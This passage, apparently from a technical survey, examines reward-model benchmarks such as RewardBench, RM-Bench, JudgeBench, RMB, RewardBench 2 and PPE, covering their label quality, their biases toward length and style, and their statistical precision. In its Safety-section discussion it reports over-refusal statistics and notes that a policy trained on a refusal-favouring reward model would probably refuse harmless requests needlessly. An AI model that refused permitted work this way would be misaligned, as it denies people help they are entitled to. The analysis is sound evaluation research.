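Style can also sway most voters in the same direction. In PPE, the longer answer won about 60% of the untied comparisons. The last column of the first table shows Frick and colleagues' separate results for comparisons that the shorter answer won. Starling-RM-34B scored 62.9% overall but 39.2% on this subset. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the highest score on the subset, although its overall accuracy was slightly below the length baseline's.

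A low score on this subset doesn't prove that a reward model has a harmful bias. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model can reasonably favor length slightly, but it will then do worse on pairs selected because the preferred answer was shorter. A score below 50% is a stronger sign of harmful bias.

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced style control to estimate how much of a model's success comes from presentation. The method adds differences in style, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

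P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · style difference)

Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the strengths and the weight γ together. Suppose model A is 0.2 stronger than model B and its longer answers add another 0.5. The formula predicts A will win 67% of the votes, since σ(0.7) is about 0.67. With style held equal, the prediction falls to σ(0.2), or about 55%.

Style control adjusts each model's overall score but leaves the individual votes unchanged. It also treats padding and useful detail the same way, so it may remove some real quality along with the bias.

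When Frick and colleagues tested policies trained with different reward models, controlling for style slightly weakened the link between PPE's human-preference metrics and the policies' ratings, but did not change the link for the correctness metrics. Part of the predictive value of the human votes may therefore come from style that appeals both to the voters behind PPE's preference data and to those who rated the policies.

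### Testing for one user's preferences

*Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark from April 2026, tests whether a reward model can identify the answer that suits a particular person, whereas style control tries to remove a taste that people share. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that lists, for each question, the points the asker wanted the answer to cover. The questions fall into three areas: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

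Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one covering the listed points and one avoiding them. Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the user's criteria, the chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three areas and the rejected answers 1.44 to 1.49. The ratings also show a small difference in general quality between the two groups, although the paper describes them as equivalent. Helpfulness, for example, averaged at least 4.89 for chosen answers and at most 4.55 for rejected ones.

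The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% in its strongest area. It scored 98% to 99% with the list of points in its prompt, so noisy labels can't explain the lower figure. But the main test gives the reward model no information about the user. Reward models can score above 50% because many users want what most people would want, and perhaps also because the rejected answers are slightly worse in general. Giving the models the user's past questions made most results worse, but accuracy recovered when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

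The researchers also tested whether the benchmark predicts downstream performance. They used six scalar reward models, a small 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and a language model to judge the final answers. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and downstream rank was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. For two competing sets of personal preferences, from Chatbot Arena and the PRISM dataset, the correlations were only 0.09 each for best-of-16, and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

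Even the new benchmark's correlations are weak. With only six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but measuring each model precisely does little to reduce the uncertainty in a correlation across six of them.

One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, accounts for most of the mismatch. It came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests. Without it, the correlations would rise to 0.70 and 0.90, so the result depends heavily on which six reward models the team picked. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up with lower average scores than the untrained model. Their rankings may reflect unstable training more than how well the reward models predict personal preferences.

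### Human votes or correctness labels?

PPE has a second set of labels, from programs that check whether an answer is correct. The argument for human votes is that most assistants exist to satisfy people, and no program can determine which of two condolence letters is better. Arena votes also compare answers to prompts that people chose to write. In Frick and colleagues' training experiment, accuracy on the votes predicted policy quality better than the correctness metrics did.

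Supporters of correctness labels can reply that the experiment measured policy quality with more votes from the same website, so voters' taste for style could raise both figures. Voters may also miss a mistake in a proof or a program, even when they are confident in their choice. A checker's verdict doesn't depend on length or formatting. The length baseline beat five reward models on the human votes but scored 46% on PPE's correctness pairs, which is worse than guessing.

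Defenders of votes can reply that Wang's objection to JudgeBench applies here too, since a developer could use the checker itself as the reward. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, which seems reasonable, but correctness labels cannot rank two correct answers when one explains the solution much more clearly.

HelpSteer3-Preference is a compromise between votes from casual visitors and automatic checks. Its annotators had relevant expertise, and Nvidia encouraged them to check facts online but barred them from using language models. They should catch more errors than casual visitors do, and they can judge responses to requests that no program can check. However, this approach requires paid specialists, whereas Arena visitors vote for free.

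## Fixed test sets, from RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Most benchmarks for reward models contain no new human votes. Their builders collect prompts, obtain good and bad answers for each, and check the labels with a program, a language model or their own reading. The source of the bad answers matters as much as who labels them, because if they differ from the good answers in length, layout or authorship, a reward model can score well by learning those differences. Its accuracy will then overstate how well it judges content.

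### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench's 2,985 pairs from 23 smaller sets, most of which other researchers had built to test language models. The sets fall into four sections:

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Responds to the prompt | Reads well but is slightly worse or off the point |
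| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a human-written math solution | Code with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a collection designed to fool language models that act as judges.

Each section's score is the reward model's ranking accuracy, except that in Reasoning the 447 math pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. The overall score in the 2024 paper also includes the older preference sets, at half the weight of a section. Some overall scores are hard to compare because not every model has results on those sets. ArmoRM, the leading model, averaged 90.8 on the four sections and 89.0 with the older sets included. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no result on the older sets, so its overall score of 88.1 is a plain average of the four sections. ArmoRM's lead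 was 0.9 points in the overall scores but 2.7 points on the four sections alone.

The Chat section was easy, and 18 of the 20 best open models scored above 90% on it. In Chat Hard, which was more revealing, Starling-RM-34B chose correctly in 91% of LLMBar's ordinary comparisons but in only 31% of the pairs where the rejected answer responded to a similar but different prompt. Random choices would have been correct about 50% of the time, so something about the off-topic answers raised their scores.

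A model's average score on the Safety section can hide large differences between types of prompts. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO-trained model, scored 76% on the section. It preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests, but preferred the helpful answer for only 42% of the harmless prompts that contain alarming words. A version of Zephyr built on Google's Gemma had the opposite fault. It preferred the refusal for only 25% of the dangerous requests and the helpful answer for 92% of the harmless prompts. A policy trained with the Qwen model would probably refuse needlessly, and one trained with the Zephyr model would probably give harmful answers.

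### Clues and errors in RewardBench

Formatting differences between correct and incorrect solutions may explain part of the rise in RewardBench's top score to over 95% during 2024. Each math pair contains a correct solution written by a person and a wrong one written by a language model. Wang's *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* cites a finding from reWordBench, a later test of robustness, that one kind of solution puts the final answer in a box and the other writes it after a row of number signs. A reward model that had learned only this difference could get every math pair right without checking any mathematics, and it would score 75% on Reasoning even if it guessed on the code pairs. Lambert and colleagues warned in 2024 that the formats in this section might have such an effect.

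Chat Hard has a related weakness because GPT-4 chose the preferred answer in many of its sets. Wang thinks this did little harm while reward models were much weaker than GPT-4 and scored around 50% on the section. Later in 2024, reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments scored differently on the parts GPT-4 had labeled than on the parts people had labeled. He concludes that features of GPT-4's style may have revealed which answer was preferred.

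Some of the labels are also wrong. Wang personally estimates that about 95% are correct. If that is right, a reward model that scores 97% must agree with the wrong label on at least 2% of the pairs, either by luck or because it has learned the same mistakes. A higher score above that level no longer indicates a better reward model.

A small human check suggests that the ceiling may be lower in places. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had three annotators compare the answers in 200 randomly sampled pairs from RewardBench and their own benchmark. The annotators agreed with RewardBench's labels 89.1% of the time on harmlessness, 74.8% on helpfulness and 72.4% on Chat Hard. The disagreements don't all indicate wrong labels, because many Chat Hard pairs are designed to mislead and may have fooled the annotators too. But a reward model that averages 95% over four sections must score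 at least 80% on each, so the leading models matched the Chat Hard labels more often than the annotators did, either because they judged the answers better or because they had learned the labels' quirks.

Sampling error makes the top of the leaderboard even harder to interpret. With this many pairs and an overall score near 95%, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.9 points, so a half-point lead could easily be due to chance.

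### RM-Bench: small errors in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such clues in *RM-Bench* by taking both answers from the same model, GPT-4o, wherever they could. For chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. In one example, an explanation of Schrödinger's cat changes by a single word, from "quantum superposition" to "quantum entanglement". One reward model scored the correct version 4.48, the wrong version 4.47, and a longer wrong version 4.66.

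For math and code, the team sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used answer keys and unit tests to pick one correct and one wrong answer. These pairs contain natural errors, the kind Frick and colleagues wanted benchmarks to use. For harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the team got needless refusals by instructing GPT-4o to be overcautious. They used a second model, an uncensored version of Llama, only to write the rejected answers to harmful requests. The paper's table lists 1,327 prompts, including 129 for chat, but its text gives the chat count as 183.

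GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each existed in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the third-best open model on RewardBench, had the following accuracy on the chat prompts:

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
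|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

Normal accuracy averages the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style (72.1% here). Easy accuracy averages the cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style (93.3%). Hard accuracy averages the cells above it, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (18.6%). FsfairX had scored 99.4% on RewardBench's Chat section, but on RM-Bench it almost always preferred a detailed wrong answer to a concise correct one.

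One possible flaw in the design is that shortening a detailed chat answer of about 350 to 400 tokens to a concise one of about 40 might remove the error. But FsfairX did better at comparing two concise answers than two detailed ones, which suggests that the summaries usually kept the error and made it easier to spot.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code. Liu and colleagues call such results worse than random guessing, which is true only of the hard comparisons. Together with the high easy accuracy, these results show that the model's preference for elaborate answers often outweighs its ability to detect errors. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO-trained model, did better on hard comparisons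 (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%). Its hard accuracy was the highest among the top 20 models, but its normal accuracy was lower than Skywork's, so high hard accuracy can come from a preference for plain answers.

RM-Bench results were also more favorable to DPO-trained models than results on the older preference sets. For each of four training datasets, a DPO model beat a conventional reward model trained on the same data by 2.0 to 5.3 points. The DPO reward was calculated using the starting model's probabilities, as its formula requires. Without them, the DPO models did worse than the conventional ones for all four datasets.

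In June 2025, Wang recommended RM-Bench as the best general benchmark for reward models. But all its prompts are in English, and its chat pairs test only whether a reward model detects factual errors, not whether it recognizes a clearer explanation or a more tactful reply.

### JudgeBench and the cost of a small sample

JudgeBench also takes both answers from one model but uses harder questions, drawn from existing tests of university-level knowledge, logical reasoning, math and code. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question several times, and JudgeBench includes only the questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Every rejected answer therefore contains a mistake that a strong model made on its own.

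According to Wang, the best conventional reward model scored only 64% on JudgeBench. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering, did better when prompted to solve the question first and then choose between the two answers. JudgeBench therefore measures the ability to solve hard problems as much as the ability to judge solutions.

The benchmark has only 350 pairs. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

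√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.64 × 0.36 / 350) ≈ 0.026

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±5 points. If JudgeBench had used a different 350 questions of the same kind, the same reward model could easily have scored 60% or 68%. For a single subject with a quarter of the pairs, the margin would be about ±10 points. Reducing the overall margin to ±1 point would take nearly 8,900 pairs.

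Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, because only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there were 70 such pairs among the 350, one model would have to get about 17 more of them right than the other, a lead of about 5 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### RMB: many situations, one labeler

RMB is much larger, with over 18,000 pairs, and covers more kinds of request. Zhou and colleagues took about 3,200 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted these into 37 situations that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. Fourteen language models of varying strength wrote the answers.

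To label the answers, GPT-4 Turbo first listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then rated every answer from 1 to 5 by how well it matched them. The benchmark pairs answers with different ratings but leaves out pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more, which would have been too easy. The harmlessness pairs include cases where neither answer is harmful but one is better. For example, when a user mentions self-harm, a compassionate refusal is better than a bare one.

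GPT-4o came first overall, and the best conventional reward model was Starling-RM-34B, which was also trained on GPT-4 labels. Wang cites this as evidence that the benchmark favors the GPT-4 family and models trained on its judgments. The detailed results only partly support this claim. On the helpfulness pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8% to GPT-4o's 81.5%, and two other models also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4o ranked first overall because of the harmlessness pairs, where some judges' safety policies led them to give neutral verdicts.

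The human check on RMB's labels also supports Wang's criticism. The annotators agreed with the helpfulness labels 75.4% of the time, but 12 of the 19 models in the results agreed with the labels more often. These models may judge better than the annotators did, or language models may share preferences with GPT-4 that people don't have. The human figure is based on at most 200 pairs, so its margin of error is at least ±6 points.

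Zhou and colleagues also report a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, based on a correlation of −0.57 between the top ten models' rankings on each. The evidence is weak. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the ten were chosen by overall score, that choice also creates a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one goal can only make the list by being strong on the other. The three models at the bottom of the full table did badly on both.

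### How RewardBench 2 was built

RewardBench 2 is the successor to RewardBench, built by a team that overlaps with the original one. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70% are chatbot messages that the WildChat project had collected with users' consent but not released. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected answers.

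| Domain | Prompts | Rejected answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors, some of them made on instruction | Two language models had to agree; spot checks by the team |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | Programs, then the team |
| Math | 183 | Contain wrong solutions | Majority vote among models, then the team |
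| Safety | 450 | Comply with a request that calls for a refusal | GPT-4o with written criteria, then the team |
| Focus | 495 | Respond to a slightly altered prompt | The team checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Are wrong answers to questions with several right ones | The team |

For Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Some rejected answers contain errors that a model made unprompted, while others come from models told to include subtle mistakes. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect. This supports Frick and colleagues' objection to artificial errors, but using only unprompted errors would have left too few items.

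In the precise-instruction domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a reward model might have to rank a poor answer that meets the constraint against an excellent one that breaks it, and it isn't clear which should rank higher. The team also removed the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because they damaged the answers too much.

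The Focus domain uses the same kind of trap as LLMBar. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. They are well written and close to the topic, but none answers the question.

RewardBench tested whether reward models favor needless refusals, but the Safety domain of RewardBench 2 does not. Each of its items has one answer that at least partly declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score very well. The same model would get 250 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs wrong. A developer who is worried about needless refusals needs a separate test.

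Reward models also tend to rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. Malik and colleagues found this by comparing how reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts. A benchmark with answers from only a few models could favor reward models from the same families, which is one reason to use answers from many.

### One right answer out of four

A reward model passes a four-answer item only if it gives the chosen answer the highest score. Random scoring would pass 25% of these items, compared with 50% of two-answer items, so there is more room between guessing and a perfect score.

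It also makes the scores look worse than accuracy on pairs. Suppose that a reward model scores the chosen answer above a rejected one 80% of the time. To pass the item, it has to win three such comparisons. If they were independent, the probability would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A reward model that is right about four pairs in five would then pass only about half of the items.

This is only an approximation because the same chosen answer appears in all three comparisons. A reward model that underrates that answer will probably get several comparisons wrong at once, so errors cluster and more items have none than multiplication predicts. The discrepancy is clearest for random guessing, where multiplication gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, but the true figure is 25%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 80% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% on four-answer items.

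The result can shift the other way when some rejected answers are harder than others. If a reward model always ranks the correct answer above two of them but ranks it above the third only 40% of the time, its average accuracy on pairs is 80%, yet it passes only 40% of the items.

RMB also has lists of one winner and at least two losers, so it allows a comparison with real reward models. GPT-4o, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 70B each got about 81% of the helpfulness pairs right and 64% to 65% of the lists. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66% on pairs to 30% on lists. The lists vary in length and contain different combinations of answers, so these drops are not an exact test of the formula.

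Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. For a reward model that scores 80% on RewardBench, the new format alone could explain nearly all of that drop. For one that scores 95%, the bell-curve calculation gives 88% under the new format, a drop of only 7 points, so most of the fall at the top of the leaderboard must come from the new material.

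### Scoring the Ties domain

Some questions have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and red deserves no higher score than green. The Ties score is based on both whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8 and violet 2.5, and gives pink, the highest-scoring wrong answer, 1.2. The gap between violet and pink is 1.3 and the spread from red to violet is only 0.5, so the reward model meets both conditions. If it gave red 5.0, it would still rank every correct answer above the wrong ones, but the spread would grow to 2.5, which is larger than the gap, and it would fail the second condition.

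Wang finds this scheme hard to understand and doubts that a reward model trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula should be expected to meet the second condition. He has a point about training, because ordinary preference pairs always name a winner and seldom teach a reward model that two answers are equal. But under the same formula, a score gap of 2.5 between red and violet predicts that people would choose red 92% of the time, which is surely wrong. A policy trained with these scores would learn to say "red" every time, and would gain more reward from doing so than from avoiding the mistake "pink".

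Bradley–Terry models can also do well on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained one from Llama 3.1 70B that scored 88.3. Another, trained from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B on two preference datasets together, scored 87.6, although training on either dataset alone gave 62.4 or less.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. The revised version of the paper gives these results for some of the leading models:

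| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 82.7 | 73.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 40.3 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 74.9 | 70.5 |
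| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 93.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.7 | 82.6 |

The paper's introduction still says that leading models score below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on math, but this is no longer true of any model in this table. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest judges of late 2026 would do.

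A scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters has the top score. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far better at math, perhaps because it can solve the problems itself, but it trails by 18 points on Focus. Specialized training data may explain this gap. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, the general Tulu preference data gave 71.3 on Focus, and a dataset from Skywork gave 93.7. Skywork had selected its data to do well on existing benchmarks, including RewardBench, which already contained the same kind of trap. A high Focus score may therefore partly reflect training on many such traps. The order was reversed on Factuality, where the Tulu data gave 74.3 and the Skywork data gave 62.9.

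The overall score is a plain average of the domain scores, so each prompt counts for more in a small domain than in a large one. One precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. The averaging also makes the overall score less precise than one would expect from 1,865 prompts. For the leading model, the margin of error is about ±2 points, as large as its lead over LMUnit.

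The margins of error are wider within a single domain. Malik and colleagues observe that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model beat both of their 70-billion-parameter models on math, but it led the better one by only 71.6 to 69.9, a difference of three prompts. It is safer to say that a small Qwen model matched a much larger Llama model, which is still a useful result.

The team tested general-purpose models such as Gemini and Claude in two ways, asking them to pick the best of the four answers or to rate each answer from 1 to 10, and reported results from whichever method worked better for each model. The models often gave several answers the same rating, so the team awarded half a point when the correct answer tied with one other for the top rating, and less for larger ties.

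### Wang's criticisms of RewardBench 2

Wang reviewed the first version in June 2025 and concluded that it was not polished enough. He was bothered most that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23rd, with math scores of 81.1 and 53.4. He doubted that the smaller model could be so much better at judging math. He was right, because in the revised table Pro leads Flash overall and scores 89.8 to 85.2 on math. The way the models were questioned may have caused the original result, since a judge's scores can depend on whether it has to rank answers or rate them.

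He also attributed much of the fall in scores since RewardBench to the precise-instruction domain, which he considers unnecessarily difficult and of little practical use. Based on the revised table, removing this domain would raise the average of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B from 75.8 to 82.8, and two other reward models with similar overall scores would gain 7 to 8 points. The domain therefore accounts for roughly a third of a 20-point drop, which is a large share for one of six domains but leaves most of the drop unexplained.

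The prompts came from real users, but the team added the constraints afterwards, and some may not be useful. People do ask for word limits and particular formats, but few would ask for an answer without the letter u. Wang's objection to JudgeBench also applies here, because a developer could use the program that checks the constraint as the reward. Still, this domain separates the top models better than Safety does. Their scores range from 35% to 66% here, while nearly all of them score around 90% or higher on Safety.

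Wang's third complaint is that language models alone decided the labels for Factuality, Focus and Safety. He describes one item in which the chosen answer misses a requirement that the rejected answers meet. According to the revised paper, the team checked every Safety item by hand, so the complaint holds only for Factuality and Focus, which contain 970 prompts, just over half of the benchmark.

He worries that such labels favor the models that produced them, but the Factuality scores show no clear sign of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree with a label for the item to stay in the benchmark, yet as a judge it scored only 73.3% on this domain, well below Claude Opus 4. That score suggests the model disagreed with its own earlier choice on about a quarter of the items, so some labels may depend on how the team worded the question. The scoring may exaggerate this inconsistency, since a judge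 that rates answers separately loses credit for ties.

*RewardEval*, a paper on the ICLR 2026 conference website, has the same abstract as the RewardBench 2 paper except for the benchmark's name. The two appear to be the same work, so their results should not count as independent evidence.

### Reused prompts

RewardBench took many of its prompts from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and other tests that developers also run on finished policies. A reward model may therefore have been trained on those prompts, a risk that Lambert and colleagues acknowledged for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Reuse can also make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. If a developer chooses a reward model by its accuracy on certain prompts and then tests the policy on the same prompts, the two results may agree even if they would not on new prompts.

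The correctness part of PPE is especially vulnerable to overfitting because it consists entirely of well-known tests such as MATH and MMLU-Pro. As Wang points out, a developer could train a reward model on checked answers to those tests. RMB's prompts come from real conversations, but these are from a part of WildChat that was already public.

To avoid these problems, Malik and colleagues made sure that none of their prompts overlapped with 20 widely used tests. But new prompts only protect a benchmark until its release, since developers can train on them afterwards. A milder form of this may have happened with RewardBench. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

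Across 17 of the team's own reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with scores on RewardBench and 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench. Three of the 17 were deliberately poor models, which inflates both figures. Without them, the correlation with RewardBench falls to about 0.90, and the two benchmarks still rank the remaining 14 models in nearly the same order.

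## Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

Most fixed tests rank reward models in a similar order, but they could still predict training results poorly. Researchers can check this directly by using each of several reward models to select answers or train a policy, then seeing whether those with higher benchmark scores produce better results. The findings are fairly encouraging for best-of-N selection and much less so for reinforcement learning.

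### Warnings from 2023 and 2024

Researchers described the problem before anyone had measured it well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) noted that judging a reward model by the policy it trains is expensive, and that the results are noisy and depend on the training setup. It also noted that human approval is used both to train the reward model and to judge the policy, so if people miss a flaw when giving feedback, they will probably miss it again when judging the policy.

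Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link under controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each one. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as imperfect stand-ins for it, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

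share achieved = (gold reward with the stand-in − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward when optimizing the gold reward itself − gold reward at the start)

Suppose the policy starts at a gold reward of 1.0. If it reaches 3.0 when it optimizes the gold reward and 2.5 when it optimizes the stand-in, it has achieved 1.5 / 2.0, or 75%, of the possible improvement. The team then compared this share with the stand-in's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and answers:

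| Link between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well the most accurate reward model did. The figure would be 1 if that model always gave the best result and 0.5 if it always came second. Accuracy helped, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

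The link may be weaker outside this experiment. All ten reward models came from the same starting model and differed mainly in random label errors, while reward models used in practice also differ in size, training data and systematic biases, such as favoring long answers.

Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the test. When they replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the model that the developer is about to train, the Spearman correlation for PPO rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and the correlation for best-of-N fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised both correlations by 0.02 to 0.03. But extra answers require more annotation, and with a fixed annotation budget they gave no significant advantage for PPO.

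The choice of prompts had a clearer effect. The Spearman correlation with PPO results weakened steadily as the team reworded more of the test prompts, while the correlation with best-of-N results changed less.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claimed that a highly accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than a moderately accurate one. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long factual answers. They varied the length of training to get accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used PPO to train policies from T5, an older family of small language models. In all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models with moderate accuracy.

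This is weak evidence for a general rule. Three other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were hardly better than those of the most accurate reward models in the experiment. A policy may therefore have seemed worse only because the judge made mistakes. The more accurate reward models had also generally trained for longer, so something other than accuracy may have caused the difference. No single explanation fits all three tasks. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more varied scores for relevance, higher and less varied scores for factuality, and lower but more varied scores for completeness. Chen and colleagues caution that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

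According to Malik and colleagues, a third paper from 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues, found that reward models that differed on accuracy benchmarks performed similarly well in PPO.

### The correctness half of PPE

None of these papers asked people to compare the trained policies. Frick and colleagues did so to validate PPE. The benchmark's correctness labels come from five established tests:

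| Test | Subject | Athene-RM-70B's accuracy on pairs | Range for the other eight reward models later used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 77% | 54–70% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 79% | 63–73% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 59% | 53–57% |
| MBPP-Plus | Programming | 68% | 44–74% |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 62% | 54–64% |

For each test, Frick and colleagues gave four language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) up to 500 prompts each and collected 32 answers per prompt. They generally dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, which removed questions that were too easy and multiple-choice questions where the few correct answers were probably guesses. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

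Researchers can use the set's 32 answers per prompt to simulate best-of-N selection for any N from 1 to 32. If 8 of the 32 answers to a prompt are correct, a random choice is right 25% of the time, whatever N is. A perfect reward model choosing from four random answers is right about 70% of the time, the chance that at least one of them is correct, and with all 32 it is always right. Real reward models fall in between. On the programming test, the accuracy of many reward models peaked and then fell as N grew, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score.

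PPE summarizes each curve by its highest point, its final point and its distance from the perfect curve. It also reports how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the accuracy on five pairs of answers per prompt. The pairs let PPE compare reward models with prompted judges, which would have difficulty ranking 32 answers at once.

### Nine reward models and nine policies

To find out which of these measures matter, Frick and colleagues trained the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each of nine reward models. They assembled 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH, without reusing questions from PPE. Before this training, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer in a preference pair. The rejected answer came from a random position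 in the reward model's ranking, and the team used the same random positions for all nine. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs.

For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. The team converted the 12,190 votes into Arena scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. The table below shows these scores and each reward model's accuracy on the two parts of PPE. The last column gives RewardBench scores for five of the nine reward models, as listed in *Think Twice* (2025), a paper on reasoning reward models.

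| Reward model | Policy's Arena score | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 69% | – |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 62% | – |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 60% | 87.6 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 64% | – |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 61% | – |
| *None (untrained policy)* | 1178 | – | – | – |
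| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 61% | 92.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 56% | 93.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 63% | 90.2 |
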